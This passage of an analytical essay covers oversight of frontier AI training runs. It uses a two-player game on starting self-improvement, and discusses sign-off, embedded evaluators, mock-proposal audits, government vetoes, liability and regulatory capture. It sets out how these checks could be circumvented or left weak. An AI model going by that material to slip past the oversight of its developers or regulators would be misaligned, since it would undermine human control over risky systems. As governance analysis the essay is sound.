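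In this second version, trust determines the choice. Let *q* be the probability that the rival starts. Starting always gives 1 − *r*, while holding back gives −*qr* on average. It follows that a player should hold back if

*q* < 1 − 1/*r*

At *r* = 3/2, holding back is the player's best choice only if it thinks the rival's chance of starting is below one third. At *r* = 10, any chance below 90% is enough. Verification is therefore most useful when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. If inspectors convinced a company that its rival's chance of starting was 10% rather than 50%, its best choice at *r* = 3/2 would change from starting to holding back.

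Requiring human authorization could make this kind of trust possible. Conitzer notes that the choice between starting and not starting may not be sharp in reality, but that people could make it so by defining a clear red line. If every large run needs a signature and leaves a record, a rival or inspector has something definite to check.

The game has only two players, who choose once and know the risk. Real companies watch each other and can respond many times, which makes cooperation easier, though their larger number makes it harder. The game also models a decision to start a self-improvement process, while most launch decisions concern another ordinary run with a much smaller *r*. A company might sensibly approve most ordinary runs and still need an agreement with its rivals before starting a self-improvement process.

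The companies complain about the lack of such an agreement. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be difficult. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. Legality is a concern because competitors who agree to hold back products can run into antitrust law.

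Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Part of Amodei's reply to the problem of rivals is that good practice spreads. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. This might persuade a rival to copy an easy practice, but it is less likely to persuade one to give up six weeks of training. Amodei wants legislation because he doesn't expect voluntary measures to reach everyone.

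### Who should sign when the company gains?

Conitzer's first game also shows why a company's own authorizer may approve too much. If one player starts alone, it gains 1 − *r* and the other loses *r*, so together they gain 1 − 2*r*. An authorizer who considers only her company will approve any run with *r* below 1, even though the two players together lose when *r* is above 1/2. If *n* parties suffer the same damage, the joint threshold falls to 1/*n*, so with ten parties the company would accept up to ten times as much risk as the group should.

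Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November illustrates the conflict. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

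Legal liability would bring a company's interests closer to everyone else's. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. But under that standard, a company wouldn't pay for harm from a run it had managed carefully, and no company could fully pay for a catastrophe whose damage exceeded its assets.

Another option is to let outsiders see the evidence. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's new models as employees have, Punto Informatico reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the reason Amodei gave in September for such arrangements. However long Anthropic's safety reports are, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

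Embedded evaluators could answer part of Tech Trenches' objection, since someone with an employee's access can probably see whether a large run has started. They could also check that the scheduler required a signature and that the compute accounts balance. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access the laboratories promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also can't refuse a run, so a company that disagrees can go ahead and accept the bad publicity.

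An outside auditor could test the authorizer as well as the records. For example, the auditor might slip a mock proposal with a known flaw among the real ones and see whether the authorizer refuses it. If she misses half of such flaws, she has a 6% chance of catching four in a row, so even a few mock proposals would reveal a weak check. The company would have to let someone else write the mock proposals and keep them secret from her staff.

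Only a government can make a refusal binding on a company that wants to continue, but governments currently play a much smaller role. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, it voluntarily informed the White House after making the decision. Under Amodei's principles, government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Mynavi News adds that authorities, following clear procedures, could block internal training and use as well as release.

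This would give the government a veto, but a run could go ahead if the agency didn't act in time. The veto also depends on legislation that President Trump could refuse to sign.

The agency would also need to know what to look for. At an October event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should proceed. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security holes to understanding how to align far more advanced AI. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining very different outcomes. An official with the power to refuse a run would face the same disagreement, though probably less for an ordinary run than for a fully autonomous one.

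A reasonable division of work is for the company's authorizer to sign off on every large run, because she can question its designers, and for embedded evaluators to confirm that the evidence and records are genuine. A government agency could hold a veto over the few largest runs and would have to approve any attempt to close the self-improvement loop. The evaluators and the agency should do their own tests.

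### China and regulatory capture

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23% of that lead if nothing made up for it, and a company that repeated the delay for every model could lose its lead within a few years. A review that takes a few days would use up far less of the lead.

Amodei also argues that the United States can protect its lead in other ways, and he supports three bills on chips and export controls. Mowshowitz agrees on this point. These measures would slow Chinese developers without requiring American ones to hurry, but they might make China less willing to accept inspections. Amodei's September plan included export controls and talks with China on AI safety, and the two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

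Le Pogam, the startup founder, predicts regulatory capture, in which large companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture. The usual response is to exempt smaller companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply some of their provisions only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden.

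A launch gate with a high compute threshold would affect fewer companies than most regulations, since few can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. It could still favour incumbents if the agency took months over each decision or asked for evidence that only a large safety team could produce. A deadline for decisions, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would make it harder for companies to protect themselves by writing one weak national rule.

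Tech Trenches suspects instead that warnings about dangerous AI are good advertising, and that a company gives up little by announcing a delay that nobody can check. Outside checks would address this suspicion better than further promises, because a company would gain less from announcing a delay if evaluators could report that it had quietly continued the work.
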